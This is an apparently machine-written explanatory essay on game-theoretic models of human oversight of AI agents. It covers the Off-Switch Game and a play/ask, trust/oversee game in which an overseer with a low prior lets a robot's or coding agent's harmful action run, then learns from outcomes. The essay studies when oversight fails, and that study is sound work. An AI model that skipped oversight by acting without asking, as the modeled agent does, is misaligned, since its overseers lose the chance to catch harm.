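# Whether repeated interaction lets a myopic overseer learn to prevent harmful actions

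## Why does a short-sighted overseer let a harmful action through?

Human oversight of an AI agent, such as a warehouse robot or a program that edits a company's software, means that a person can stop or correct what the agent is about to do. Nobody can inspect every action, so the overseer has to choose when to step in, usually knowing less about the action than the agent does. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide, can be used to work out when this oversight fails.

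A *myopic* overseer does whatever looks best in the current round given her beliefs, and ignores what her choice will teach her or lead to later. If she starts out thinking that the agent is probably safe, she may let a harmful action through. She may reconsider after seeing the damage, but whether she does so soon enough to prevent the next harm depends partly on how she came to make the mistake, which a single round is enough to show.

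### Types, beliefs and Bayes' rule

Each player in such a game has private facts that the other has to guess. John Harsanyi, the economist who worked out how to analyse these games in the late 1960s, treated each player as one of several *types*. According to the economics site Econlib, a type in his scheme covers what the player wants and what probabilities the player puts on the other players' types. Here, a type means any lasting private fact about a player. The agent's type is whether the action it proposes is safe or harmful, and the overseer's type is how much she values or dreads the possible results.

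The guess is a probability. A player's *prior* is the probability she holds before seeing a piece of evidence, and her *posterior* is the probability she holds afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, and then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives the example of a drug test in a population where 3% of people use heroin. The test correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of non-users. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, the probability that he uses heroin is 0.03 × 0.95 / (0.03 × 0.95 + 0.97 × 0.10), or about 22.7%. This is more than seven times the prior, but the prior was so low that he is still probably not a user.

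Let q be the probability the overseer assigns to the agent's proposal being of the harmful type. Most of what follows depends on q.

### From the Off-Switch Game to the oversight game

In the earliest of the models that led up to this problem, the robot does not know what the human wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot earn the same reward, but only the human knows what produces it, and the robot has to find out by interacting with her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) focuses on a single decision, in which the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow or stop it. The paper proves that if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better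 whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her. This is because the human stops the action only when stopping helps her, and the robot wants what she wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) rebuilds the model in Harsanyi's terms and lets the human choose wrongly with some probability, which can give the robot a reason not to wait.

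A human supervising a machine with better sensors than hers is unlikely to know everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see only part of the situation, and shows that the best joint plan sometimes has the AI act without waiting for the human, even though she is perfectly rational. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) introduces a game with a different interface that runs over many steps. The agent chooses between *play* (carry out the action) and *ask* (refer it to the overseer), while the overseer chooses between *trust* (let a referred action run) and *oversee* (correct or stop it). Neither player has private information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps these moves but gives each player private information. Only the overseer knows what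 she values, and only the agent knows how good its proposal is.

### The game, move by move

Tong's game can run for many rounds, but the failure already appears when it has only one. That round goes as follows.

1. Chance settles both types. The overseer learns hers and the agent learns its own. Both know the odds, so both know q, and both know b, the agent's probability that the overseer is the kind who would want a harmful action stopped.
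2. A fixed, pretrained policy proposes an action, and both players see the proposal.
3. The agent picks ask or play. At the same moment the overseer picks trust or oversee, without seeing what the agent has picked.
4. If the agent plays, the action runs whatever the overseer has picked. If it asks and she has picked trust, the action runs as well. If it asks and she has picked oversee, she applies the correction she thinks best, which in the simplest version means either leaving the action alone or switching it off for that round.
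5. Both players receive the same payoff: the worth of the outcome to the overseer, minus a cost if the agent asked, minus a further cost if she then oversaw. A switched-off action is worth zero before those costs.

The overseer cannot override a play. Overman and Bayati meant this rule to describe settings in which forced intervention is too costly or infeasible, so that safety depends on the agent's willingness to submit to scrutiny. Her position is therefore weaker than the word "overseer" suggests, because she can only choose how to respond if the agent asks her, and it may never ask.

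The shared payoff is just as important for interpreting the result. When something goes wrong, the agent loses exactly what the overseer loses, so they have no conflict of interest. The game also involves no deception.

### The warehouse

In Tong's running example, a floor operator with no background in robotics supervises a wheeled robot arm. The robot proposes a fast, long-reach grab at an item on a top shelf. Its depth cameras and force sensors show that the shelf bracket has partly collapsed and that the grab will bring the stack down. The operator cannot read the sensor data. She sees only what happens on the floor afterwards, and she knows how much she values each outcome.

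| Result on the floor | Probability if safe | Probability if harmful | Worth to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick 30% faster, no incident | 0.80 | 0 | +500 |
| Faster, with minor misalignment | 0.15 | 0 | +200 |
| Normal pick, instability later | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Item dropped, minor spill | 0 | 0.20 | −700 |
| Stack topples, aisle blocked | 0 | 0.70 | −1,000 |

If the proposal is safe, its expected value is 0.80 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 = +430. If it is harmful, its expected value is 0.70 × (−1,000) + 0.20 × (−700) = −840. Tong chose these figures to illustrate the mechanism, and they are not estimates of how often real robots drop things.

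The operator's prior probability of harm is q = 0.30, so she expects the grab to be worth 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 301 − 252 = +49. Switching it off would be worth 0, so she trusts it, which is the correct choice given the information she is using.

She would stop the action if she thought the robot only slightly more likely to cause harm. Stopping it and letting it run are equally good when 430(1 − q) = 840q, which gives q* = 430/1,270, or about 0.34. A myopic overseer stops the action when q is above this *oversight threshold* and lets it run otherwise. When overseeing costs nothing, as here, q* is the gain from a safe action divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a harmful one. A more useful agent therefore gets more latitude. Doubling the safe payoff to 860 raises the threshold to 0.51, so she would allow an action she thought had an even chance of wrecking the aisle. Making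 the harm ten times worse instead lowers the threshold to about 0.05. With the original payoffs, a cost of 100 per intervention would raise it to 0.42.

The robot is unsure what kind of operator it has. Tong allows for a second kind, who values even a harmful grab at zero or more and so would never want it stopped. The robot considers the two kinds equally likely, so b, the probability that the operator minds the harm, is 0.5. Asking lowers the payoff by 100. If an operator who minds the harm stopped the grab when asked, asking about a harmful grab would save 840 with probability b. Asking would then be worthwhile whenever 840b exceeds 100, meaning b is above the threshold b* = 100/840, or about 0.12. At b = 0.5, well above that threshold, asking would be worth 420 − 100 = 320 on average in the harmful case.

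The robot can work out the operator's reasoning. It knows that q is 0.30, which is below 0.34, so she will trust it. The other kind of operator would trust it anyway. Asking would lower the result by 100 without preventing the grab, so the robot plays without asking, and the expected result is −840. If it had asked and she had stopped it, the result would have been −100.

The operator lets this grab through indirectly, because the robot can predict her answer. She never considers the grab and approves it. The robot knows that the bracket will give way and would prefer the grab not to happen, but under the rules it has no move that prevents it.

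Tong describes the same pattern in software, where a chief executive without technical training supervises a coding agent. The agent proposes to refactor the login module, but it has found a timing bug in the code that the change would expose, causing intermittent login failures under heavy use. With the same payoffs and prior as in the machinery example, the executive lets the change through and the bug ships.

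In general, the failure occurs whenever b is above b* and q is at or below q*. Tong calls this region a "slab" of avoidable harm, after its shape on a graph of the two beliefs. Inside it, the agent knows that the action is harmful, and asking would be worthwhile if the overseer acted on it. But she would not, so the agent does not ask. Below b*, a harmful action also runs, but the expected benefit of asking is too small to justify it, so even a well-coordinated pair would let the action run.

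### What happens when she believes the ask

Now suppose both know that the robot asks when the grab is harmful and plays otherwise. A harmful-type robot then asks with probability 1 and a safe-type robot with probability 0, so when the robot asks, Bayes' rule gives the operator a posterior probability of harm of 0.30 × 1 / (0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0) = 1. Allowing the grab would give her −840 and switching it off gives 0, so she switches it off.

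Tong proves that for this simple version of the game, no other plan does better for the pair as long as b is above b*. This plan's average gain over always playing, across safe and harmful proposals, is q × (840b − 100) per round. In the warehouse, that is 0.30 × 320 = 96. The prior q affects how much the pair gains from the understanding, but not whether the robot should ask. If only one grab in a hundred were harmful, the average gain would fall to 3.2, but the robot should still ask every time it found a broken bracket. The oversight threshold of 0.34 no longer matters, because the operator never has to decide from her prior.

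The understanding works only because the safe type doesn't ask. If the robot asked about everything, her belief would stay at 0.30 after each ask and she would trust as before, with 100 wasted each time. Selective deference also does better in Garber and colleagues' model. In their example, an AI is about to delete some files for a user. The AI knows whether its code is written for the old or the new version of her operating system, but only she knows which version she runs. If the AI always waits for her decision, their best average payoff is 1. If it runs the old code immediately and waits only with the new code, which can crash the older system, they average 1.75.

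The signal does not have to be perfect either. With a prior of 0.30, the odds of harm are 3 to 7, or 0.43, and the threshold corresponds to odds of 430 to 840, or 0.51. An ask would raise the operator's estimate above the threshold if harmful-type robots asked only about 1.2 times as often as safe-type robots. A robot that asked about every broken bracket and three-quarters of sound ones would still give her enough evidence to act. Such a weak signal is enough because her prior is already close to the threshold. At a prior of 0.05, an ask would have to be almost ten times as likely to come from the harmful type as from the safe type.

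### Where the fault lies

The overseer in the failure region would wrongly treat an ask as uninformative, even though her arithmetic is correct and her prior may be reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, Bayesian updating must use the totality of one's new evidence, and being asked is part of that evidence. The same requirement applies in signalling games, in which an informed player sends a message to an uninformed one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) casts the human as the sender and requires the receiver's belief after a message to follow from Bayes' rule and the sender's actual strategy. In Tong's game the agent is the sender, and the myopic overseer's rule fails that requirement.

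Tong lists some reasons an overseer might behave this way, such as not knowing what the agent means by asking, not believing it, or using an interface that doesn't present the ask as a warning. People also make this mistake when none of these reasons applies. In *Cursed Rationalizability*, Cohen and Li (2026) study players who correctly forecast how often others take each action and correctly judge how likely each state of the world is, but respond as if actions and states were unrelated. Economists call such players "cursed", after the winner's curse in auctions. The winner of an auction has probably overestimated the prize, since everyone else bid less, and bidders in laboratory experiments persistently fail to allow for this.

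Cohen and Li's opening example is close in structure to the warehouse. The state of the world is good with probability 3/4, and an informed player takes part only when it is good. An uninformed player must decide whether to enter. Entering pays 1 if the informed player is there; otherwise it pays −1 in the good state and −5 in the bad one. Since the informed player stays away only in the bad state, entering is worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−5) = −1/2. A cursed player also expects the informed player to be absent one time in four, but she uses her prior to value entering in that case, which gives 3/4 × (−1) + 1/4 × (−5) = −2. She therefore values entering at 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−2) = +1/4, and enters. A fully cursed overseer in Tong's game would follow the myopic rule exactly. However often she expected to be asked, she would evaluate each ask at q = 0.30, compute +49, and trust.

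The order of moves may make this worse. In *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022), Cohen and Li model people who overlook what a hypothetical event would reveal but draw the right conclusion once they see it happen. Experiments on voting, trading and auctions support this pattern. Tong's overseer must choose trust or oversee before she knows whether the agent will ask. To choose correctly, she must reason that her choice only takes effect if the agent asks, and that an ask would mean trouble. An interface that showed her the ask before she chose might remove much of the problem. None of those experiments involved people supervising AI agents, though, so this is a guess by analogy.

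Correcting the overseer's bias would not necessarily prevent the failure. Suppose she can interpret an ask correctly, but the agent expects her to trust and so never asks. Her choice between trust and oversee then never takes effect, so she loses nothing by choosing trust. Given that choice, the agent is right not to give up 100 to ask. Both are responding as well as they can to each other, but the stack still comes down. This is a coordination problem, and it can persist after the original misunderstanding is gone.

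The overseer could avoid this mistake by considering the payoffs from the agent's side. An agent with a safe proposal can only lose by asking. Asking lowers its payoff by 100, and at best the action runs as it would have anyway; at worst she stops an action worth 430. An agent that shares her goals will therefore never ask about a safe action, whatever it expects her to do, so if it asks, its proposal must be harmful. An overseer who follows this reasoning has reason to pick oversee without any prior agreement, and an agent with a harmful proposal that expects her to follow it has reason to ask. She must be quite confident, however, that the agent shares her goals and knows the quality of its proposal. Both are true by assumption in the model, but an operator on a real warehouse floor could reasonably doubt either.

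Tong's word "myopic" thus covers both a failure to learn from asks and a failure to look ahead. In a single round, only the failure to learn does damage, because there are no later rounds to consider. An overseer who cared only about today would stop the grab if she treated the ask as evidence, and one who cared deeply about next year would still compute +49 and trust if she didn't. Looking ahead starts to matter when rounds repeat, because what the overseer allows in one round affects what she will know in the next.

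The failure region also treats q as fixed, but in a working warehouse it would change. Even an operator who learns nothing from the agent's asks can see whether the aisle is blocked and use Bayes' rule to update her belief. Her belief is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.34, so the gap looks small. Tong, who analyzes repeated rounds, is hopeful that she will cross it. The remaining questions are whether the outcomes she sees over those rounds move her belief past the threshold when the agent never gives her a warning she believes, and whether the harm stops once they do.

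## Do the overseer's beliefs converge to the truth?

In Tong's repeated game, the overseer's beliefs converge to the truth. If the agent is of the harmful type and keeps carrying out the same action, her belief q tends to 1, even if she never treats an ask as a warning. She learns only from what happens after the agent acts, so Tong calls this *passive learning*. Most of the doubt about applying the result to a real workplace comes from the proof's assumptions.

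### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule is easier to follow over many rounds if it uses odds. The odds of harm are q/(1 − q). Write h(o) for the probability of outcome o if the agent is harmful, and s(o) for its probability if the agent is safe. When the overseer sees o, she multiplies her odds by the ratio of the two:

new odds = old odds × h(o)/s(o)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If q₀ is her prior and qₙ is her belief after n outcomes, then

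log(qₙ/(1 − qₙ)) = log(q₀/(1 − q₀)) + X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ, where Xᵢ = log(h(oᵢ)/s(oᵢ)).

The left-hand side is her *log-odds*, which is 0 when q is one half and grows without limit as q approaches 1. Each X is the weight of evidence from one outcome, positive if that outcome is more likely under the harmful type and negative if it is less likely. Her prior sets only the starting point.

If the agent really is harmful, the average size of a step is

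η = the sum over all outcomes of h(o) × log(h(o)/s(o)).

This is the *information rate*, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions. It can never be negative, because log x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Substituting s(o)/h(o) for x shows that −η is at most the sum of h(o) × (s(o)/h(o) − 1), which is zero because s(o) and h(o) each sum to 1. So η is positive whenever the two types produce different distributions of outcomes. The overseer's beliefs then move towards the truth on average, although a single outcome can mislead her.

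### An example with slow evidence

The warehouse example is poorly suited to showing this process because its evidence is overwhelming. A harmful grab topples the stack or drops the item nine times in ten, and a safe grab never does either, so the first such accident raises the operator's belief in the harmful type to 1. The only other result of a harmful grab, a normal pick with instability later, is twice as likely under the harmful type as under the safe one. It raises her belief from 0.30 to 0.46, already above her threshold of 0.34.

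A hazard is harder to spot if it only makes ordinary accidents more frequent. Suppose, for illustration, that each round of an action is worth +100 to the overseer without an incident and −600 with one. Incidents happen in 10% of rounds if the agent is safe and in 20% if it is harmful. The action is then worth an average of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = +30 per round if the agent is safe, and 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 600 = −40 if it is harmful. With free oversight, the threshold q* is 30/70, or about 0.43. An overseer who starts with a 0.30 probability that the agent is harmful values the action at 0.70 × 30 − 0.30 × 40 = +9 and allows it.

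An incident doubles her odds of harm, since 0.20/0.10 = 2, and so adds 0.693 to her log-odds. A round without an incident multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.90, or 8/9, and so subtracts 0.118. Here is how her belief moves if the only incident in the first five rounds comes in round 3:

| Round | Outcome | Odds of harm | Log-odds | Belief q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.429 | −0.847 | 0.300 |
| 1 | No incident | 0.381 | −0.965 | 0.276 |
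| 2 | No incident | 0.339 | −1.083 | 0.253 |
| 3 | Incident | 0.677 | −0.390 | 0.404 |
| 4 | No incident | 0.602 | −0.507 | 0.376 |
| 5 | No incident | 0.535 | −0.625 | 0.349 |

One incident in five rounds is the harmful type's average. The overseer's log-odds have risen by 0.222, or 0.044 per round, which matches the information rate η = 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.044. If the agent had been safe, her log-odds would have fallen by 0.037 per round on average (0.1 × ln 2 + 0.9 × ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.037), and her belief would have drifted towards 0.

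The overseer's belief that the agent is harmful fell in four of the five rounds. Although the agent is harmful, she becomes slightly more confident in it in most rounds, until an occasional incident more than cancels the reassurance. It takes almost six quiet rounds to offset one incident, so in the long run her belief rises if incidents make up more than about 14.5% of rounds and falls if they make up less.

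### Why the belief tends to 1

Tong's Proposition 3(i) covers the case where a harmful agent carries out the same action forever and the overseer's prior is below the threshold. Under the assumptions discussed below, qₙ tends to 1 *almost surely* (with probability 1).

The proof applies the strong law of large numbers to the steps X₁, X₂ and so on. These are independent and have the same distribution because the type and the action never change. They are bounded because there are finitely many outcomes, each with a finite log-likelihood ratio. The average of the first n steps therefore tends to η almost surely. Since η is positive, their sum grows without limit, roughly like η × n. The log-odds are this sum plus a finite starting value, so they also grow without limit, and q tends to 1.

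Convergence depends on the law of large numbers, so the overseer can still be badly wrong after 100 rounds, as the slow-evidence example shows. A typical run of 100 rounds with the harmful agent contains 20 incidents, which brings the log-odds to −0.85 + 20 × 0.693 − 80 × 0.118, or about 3.6, and the belief to 0.97. But about one run in forty contains 12 incidents or fewer, and an overseer who has seen exactly 12 puts the probability of harm at 0.05. She has reasoned correctly but is further from the truth than when she started. Such misleading runs are very rare over 1,000 rounds. The harmful agent then averages 200 incidents with a standard deviation of about 13, so a total below the break-even figure of 145 would be more than four standard deviations from the average.

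Tong lets the action continue forever only to establish what the belief converges to. In the game, a myopic overseer becomes willing to stop the action once its belief passes q*. From then on, the agent may have reason to ask, so the rounds may no longer be identical.

### What each assumption contributes

Chance picks the agent's type once, before the first round, and the type then stays fixed. If chance instead picked a new type each round, past outcomes would be evidence only about past types. Suppose each pick had a 30% probability of being the harmful type. Incidents would then occur in 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13% of rounds, which is below the break-even rate of 14.5%. An overseer who wrongly believed the type was fixed would become almost certain that the agent was the safe type.

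The warehouse story fits this assumption awkwardly. A shelf bracket that has given way will presumably be repaired, and then the hazard is gone. The operator's experience carries over to the next grab only if the type is a lasting fact about the robot. Tong describes her lesson this way, as learning that "high-speed retrievals from this robot tend to drop loads". That lesson is sensible, but it is about how the robot behaves, whereas the original hazard was one broken shelf.

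When the agent repeats the same action, every step is an independent draw from one distribution. In ordinary use, though, a robot would propose different actions in different situations, and some of them might look the same whether the robot was safe or harmful. Tong therefore requires the action the agent actually takes to be informative, because another action that would expose a harmful agent does not help if the agent never takes it.

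Both players see the outcomes in Tong's game. Only the overseer needs to see them for her belief to converge, but seeing them lets the agent keep track of q and so predict whether she would stop an action if asked.

*Common support* means that any outcome possible under one type is also possible under the other, which keeps each step finite. The warehouse violates this condition because a safe grab never topples the stack, so learning is faster there. A harmful agent can only produce outcomes that are possible under the harmful type, so no outcome can wrongly rule that type out. The belief would therefore still converge without common support. Tong needs the condition mainly to bound how long the belief takes to cross the threshold.

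In this model, the requirement that η be positive follows from the other assumptions, although it looks like the most demanding of them. The overseer's payoff depends only on the outcome she observes. If both types produced the same distribution of outcomes, the action would be worth the same to her under either, so it could not be worth +30 under one and −40 under the other. Any action harmful enough to cause the original problem must therefore produce a different distribution of outcomes under each type.

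The stronger assumption is that the overseer can see everything she cares about. A robot that gradually weakens the racks, or a coding agent that exposes customer data in a system nobody checks, could do serious damage while looking the same to her as a safe agent. η would then be zero, and her belief would stay at 0.30 forever.

η can be tiny even when nothing is hidden. Suppose incidents in the slow-evidence example instead happen in 0.1% of safe rounds and 0.2% of harmful ones, and each causes a loss of 69,900. The action is still worth +30 if the agent is safe and −40 if it is harmful, so the threshold is unchanged. But η falls from 0.044 to about 0.0004, so each round provides less than a hundredth as much evidence. The overseer will still become certain eventually, but she learns much more slowly from rare disasters than from frequent small accidents with the same average loss.

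Finally, her prior probability of harm must be above 0. With a prior of 0.001, her initial log-odds are −6.9 instead of −0.85, so she takes longer to converge but reaches the same belief. If her prior is exactly 0, her log-odds start at minus infinity, and no finite amount of evidence can change them.

### Identifying the type

Tong's result is a simple case of a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a complete proof. Suppose that an unknown quantity θ is drawn from the observer's prior, and that the observer then sees independent observations from a distribution that depends on θ. The quantity could be one of two types, or an incident rate anywhere between 0 and 1. Doob's main condition is *identifiability*, which means that different values of θ give different distributions. Under this condition, the observer's posterior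 almost surely concentrates on the true value, meaning that the posterior probability of any neighbourhood of that value, however small, tends to 1.

The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian's expected belief after the next observation equals her current belief. A process with this property is a *martingale*, and a bounded martingale almost surely converges to a limit. Here, the limit is what she would believe after seeing the whole infinite stream of observations. Since the observations are independent, the stream reveals the long-run frequency of every kind of outcome, which determines the distribution. Because θ is identifiable, the distribution in turn determines θ.

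When the overseer considers two types, identifiability means that the types differ in their outcomes, so Doob's theorem gives Proposition 3(i) without assuming common support. The theorem also implies that her belief would converge to the safe type if the agent were safe. Tong's more distinctive contribution is a bound on how many rounds the overseer needs to cross the threshold.

Doob's guarantee can fail for values of θ whose combined prior probability is 0. There are no such values when there are two types and both have positive prior probability. But as Miller notes, critics have pointed out that an observer could put all her prior probability on one value. The theorem would still be true, but she would be wrong forever unless that value were right. Miller replies that a well-chosen prior makes the exceptional set very small in many practical models. This defence is weaker when θ has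 infinitely many dimensions, because the exceptional set can then be large even under a prior that seems reasonable. An overseer who tried to allow for every way an agent might behave would face this problem. She can avoid it by considering only two types, at the risk that neither describes the agent.

### Predicting what comes next

An overseer may care less about the agent's type than about what will happen if she lets it act. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic theorem on this kind of learning in 1962. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains the theorem through two observers who watch the same endless stream of events with different beliefs, P and Q. The belief Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P if Q assigns probability 0 to every event to which P assigns probability 0. When this condition holds and the stream follows the probabilities in Q, the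 observers' forecasts almost surely merge, meaning that the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event, including events about the infinite future, shrinks to 0.

Let Q be the process that actually generates the events. In the slow-evidence example, the overseer's overall belief P is 0.30 times the harmful-type process plus 0.70 times the safe-type process. If the agent is harmful, Q is the harmful-type process, so every event has at least 0.30 times as much probability under P as under Q. Q is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to P, and the overseer's forecasts will come to match Q's probabilities. The theorem doesn't require the rounds to be independent or identically distributed, so it also covers agents whose behaviour depends on what has happened so far.

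*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging, as well as sufficient. In QuantEcon's example of how merging fails, one observer is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and another is certain that it lands heads 75% of the time. Because both are certain, neither ever changes her mind, and their forecasts of the next toss differ by 45 percentage points however many tosses they watch.

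Merging is also more than a myopic overseer needs, because it requires agreement about the whole future and the overseer uses only its forecast for the next step. QuantEcon simulates two less stubborn observers of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. They initially expect heads about 11% and 89% of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point, but the largest gap in their forecasts about the whole future is still 23 percentage points.

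The same gap between either observer's beliefs and the truth would never close. Both observers spread their priors smoothly over all possible rates, so each gives zero probability to the long-run rate being exactly 65%, even though it is certain to be. Even so, their forecasts for the next toss converge to 65%. A myopic overseer who was unsure of an agent's exact incident rate would be in the same position. She could never forecast the infinite future correctly, but she would learn the right odds for the next round, which are the only odds she uses.

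### Predicting another player

A player is harder to forecast when that player is also learning. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, study players who repeat the same game forever, each starting with private beliefs about the others' strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for responding to any history of play. If each player's beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use, Bayesian updating eventually lets all the players predict future play accurately. If they also choose strategies to maximise their payoffs, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

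"Compatible" means absolutely continuous, as in Blackwell and Dubins. A player's beliefs satisfy this condition if they give positive probability, however small, to her opponents' actual strategies, which game theorists call a *grain of truth*. Kalai and Lehrer's players plan for the long run, but Jordan obtained a related result in 1991 for myopic players, who are closer to Tong's overseer.

A grain of truth is hard to provide because an opponent's strategy depends on what he believes about her, which depends on what she believes about him. A set of hypotheses broad enough to include every sensible strategy can therefore fail to include the best responses to itself. *Impossibility of predicting* (2012), which builds on work by Kalai and Lehrer, Jordan and others, presents very simple games of incomplete information in which the players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately,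 and almost never come close to an equilibrium.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) offers a way around the problem by constructing a rich class of strategies for which Bayesian players do meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition. It gives all the players access to a shared *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. This shows that sophisticated players can meet the condition without contradiction, but it is weaker evidence that a human operator and a warehouse robot would meet it.

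Tong's overseer avoids the difficulty because, in the model, she starts with the right hypotheses. While her belief is at or below the threshold, both types of agent play. She can therefore predict the agent's move perfectly from the first round, but she learns about its type only from what happens after the move. Her problem would be harder if the agent could choose its behaviour to influence her conclusions.

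### When the type stays unknown

A learner can predict the other player's actions accurately without ever learning that player's type. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives an example with two actions, C and D. The other player is one of two types, and both types choose C whenever the learner chose C in the previous round. If she chose D, one type switches to D forever with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5.

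A learner who always plays C will predict the other player correctly in every round, but her belief about its type will never change, because both types behave the same way when she only plays C. Playing D once would give her some evidence. If she starts with equal probabilities and the other player immediately switches to D, her probability for the more easily provoked type rises from 1/2 to 5/6. Both types then play D forever, so she will predict every later move correctly but never become certain of the type.

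Something similar can happen in a warehouse where a robot may be one of two types. Both types have incidents in 10% of grabs from ordinary shelves. On overloaded shelves, the safe type still has incidents in 10% of grabs, but the harmful type has them in 60%. As long as only ordinary shelves come up, the operator's forecasts are correct, and her probability that the robot is the harmful type stays at 0.30. After a thousand such grabs, she may feel that she knows the robot well, but she will still have that same probability when the first overloaded shelf arrives.

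Not knowing the agent's type does the overseer no harm on the ordinary shelves, because both types produce the same outcomes there and the right decision is the same for both. It matters when the situation changes, and a long record of accurate predictions does not protect her then. Repetition offers limited help because Kalai and Lehrer's result is about the path that play actually takes. Neither their theorem nor Blackwell and Dubins's implies that the overseer will know what the agent would have done under different conditions.

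Evidence can also run out gradually. Suppose the operator takes a noisy sensor reading each round, with a standard deviation of 1. The readings average 0 if the robot is safe, and the reading in round m averages 2/m if it is harmful. The evidence from round m then averages 2/m², which adds up to only about 3.3 over infinitely many rounds. Starting from −0.85, her log-odds would settle at about 2.4 on average, a belief of about 0.92, so she would never become certain of the robot's type. If the difference shrank more slowly, as 2 divided by the square root of m, the evidence would add up without limit and she would become certain. QuantEcon uses these two patterns to illustrate Shizuo Kakutani's 1948 theorem, which gives the exact condition separating the two cases. When the evidence fades too fast to identify the type, the two types' futures have also become so similar that forecasts based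 on either one agree.

### Learning from hypothesised behaviours

Albrecht and colleagues study a learner that starts with a list of possible behaviours, or types, for the other players, updates its beliefs as it watches them act, and uses those beliefs to plan its own moves. Their first theorem extends Kalai and Lehrer's result to games in which the situation changes from round to round. It applies if the other players' types are fixed, the true types are on the list, and the learner gives every type on the list a positive prior probability. The learner multiplies the probabilities of the observed actions, as Bayes' rule requires for a fixed type. For any percentage error, however small, there is then a time after which the true probability of every possible continuation differs from the learner's forecast by at most that percentage of the forecast.

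These results also depend heavily on the type being fixed. Suppose that one type always chooses A, another always chooses B, and the type is redrawn at random each round. Once a learner who assumes a fixed type has seen both actions, both types have a likelihood of 0. Bayes' rule then requires dividing by 0, so the learner's updated belief is undefined.

One remedy is to add the probabilities from each round instead of multiplying them, so that a single contradiction can't eliminate a type. This handles the case of A and B correctly, but Albrecht and colleagues show that it can go wrong when the types overlap. Suppose one type always chooses A and another chooses A or B with equal probability. If the first type is the true one, multiplying leads to certainty about it, while adding gives it a probability of only 2/3, however long the game lasts. They prove that the additive rule converges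 to the correct probabilities if, in the long run, different types stop choosing the same actions and each type stops behaving randomly.

An overseer dealing with accidents can't count on either condition. In the slow-evidence example, both types behave randomly and mostly produce rounds without incidents. If the agent is harmful, an additive overseer would credit the harmful type with an average of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 per round, and the safe type with 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. Her belief that the agent is harmful would start at 0.30 and settle at about 0.28, so even after watching it indefinitely she would trust it slightly more than she did at the start. A rule that protects her against changing types would therefore prevent her from identifying a fixed one, so she has to know whether the type can change before she can choose a rule.

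Albrecht and colleagues also tested how much initial beliefs matter when the conditions for convergence hold. Their learner played 78 different two-player games, choosing among ten hypothesised types for the other player that always included the true one. It often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and in most cases within twenty. In many of the games, however, its prior still affected its payoffs long afterwards. Different priors led it to make different opening moves, the other player adapted to those moves, and the game continued along a different path even after the learner had identified the other player's type.

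## How much harm comes first, and does it then stop?

The overseer's losses while she learns depend on how soon her belief passes the threshold q*, because she is unwilling to stop the action before then. Convergence alone does not limit these losses, but Tong bounds the average number of harmful rounds before her belief passes q*. Whether the harm then ends depends on both her and the agent.

### Counting the harmful rounds

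Suppose the agent is of the harmful type and keeps carrying out the same action while the overseer's belief is at or below q*. Let L be the distance in log-odds from her prior q₀ to the threshold:

L = log(q*/(1 − q*)) − log(q₀/(1 − q₀)).

Let τ be the number of outcomes she sees up to and including the one that takes her past the threshold, and let M be the largest upward step that a single outcome can cause. Tong's Proposition 3(ii) states that

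L/η ≤ E[τ] ≤ (L + M)/η,

where E[τ] is the average of τ and η is the information rate. Her log-odds rise by η per round on average, so covering a distance L should take about L/η rounds.

The proof has to deal with a complication, which is that τ depends on the steps being added up. The count always ends on an upward step, and this might seem to bias the total. An identity that Abraham Wald published in the 1940s, which Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) review in *Beyond boundaries*, shows that it does not. Whether the count reaches round n depends only on the outcomes before round n, so the step in round n is still a fresh draw with average η. It adds η times the probability that the count gets that far. Summing over all n gives an average total gain of η × E[τ]. (The identity requires E[τ] to be finite. Tong proves this by showing that the probability of still being below the threshold after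 n rounds shrinks geometrically.)

When the overseer crosses the threshold, her log-odds have risen by L plus an overshoot. The overshoot is above 0 and at most M, because the last step started at or below it. So η × E[τ] lies between L and L + M, and dividing by η gives the result.

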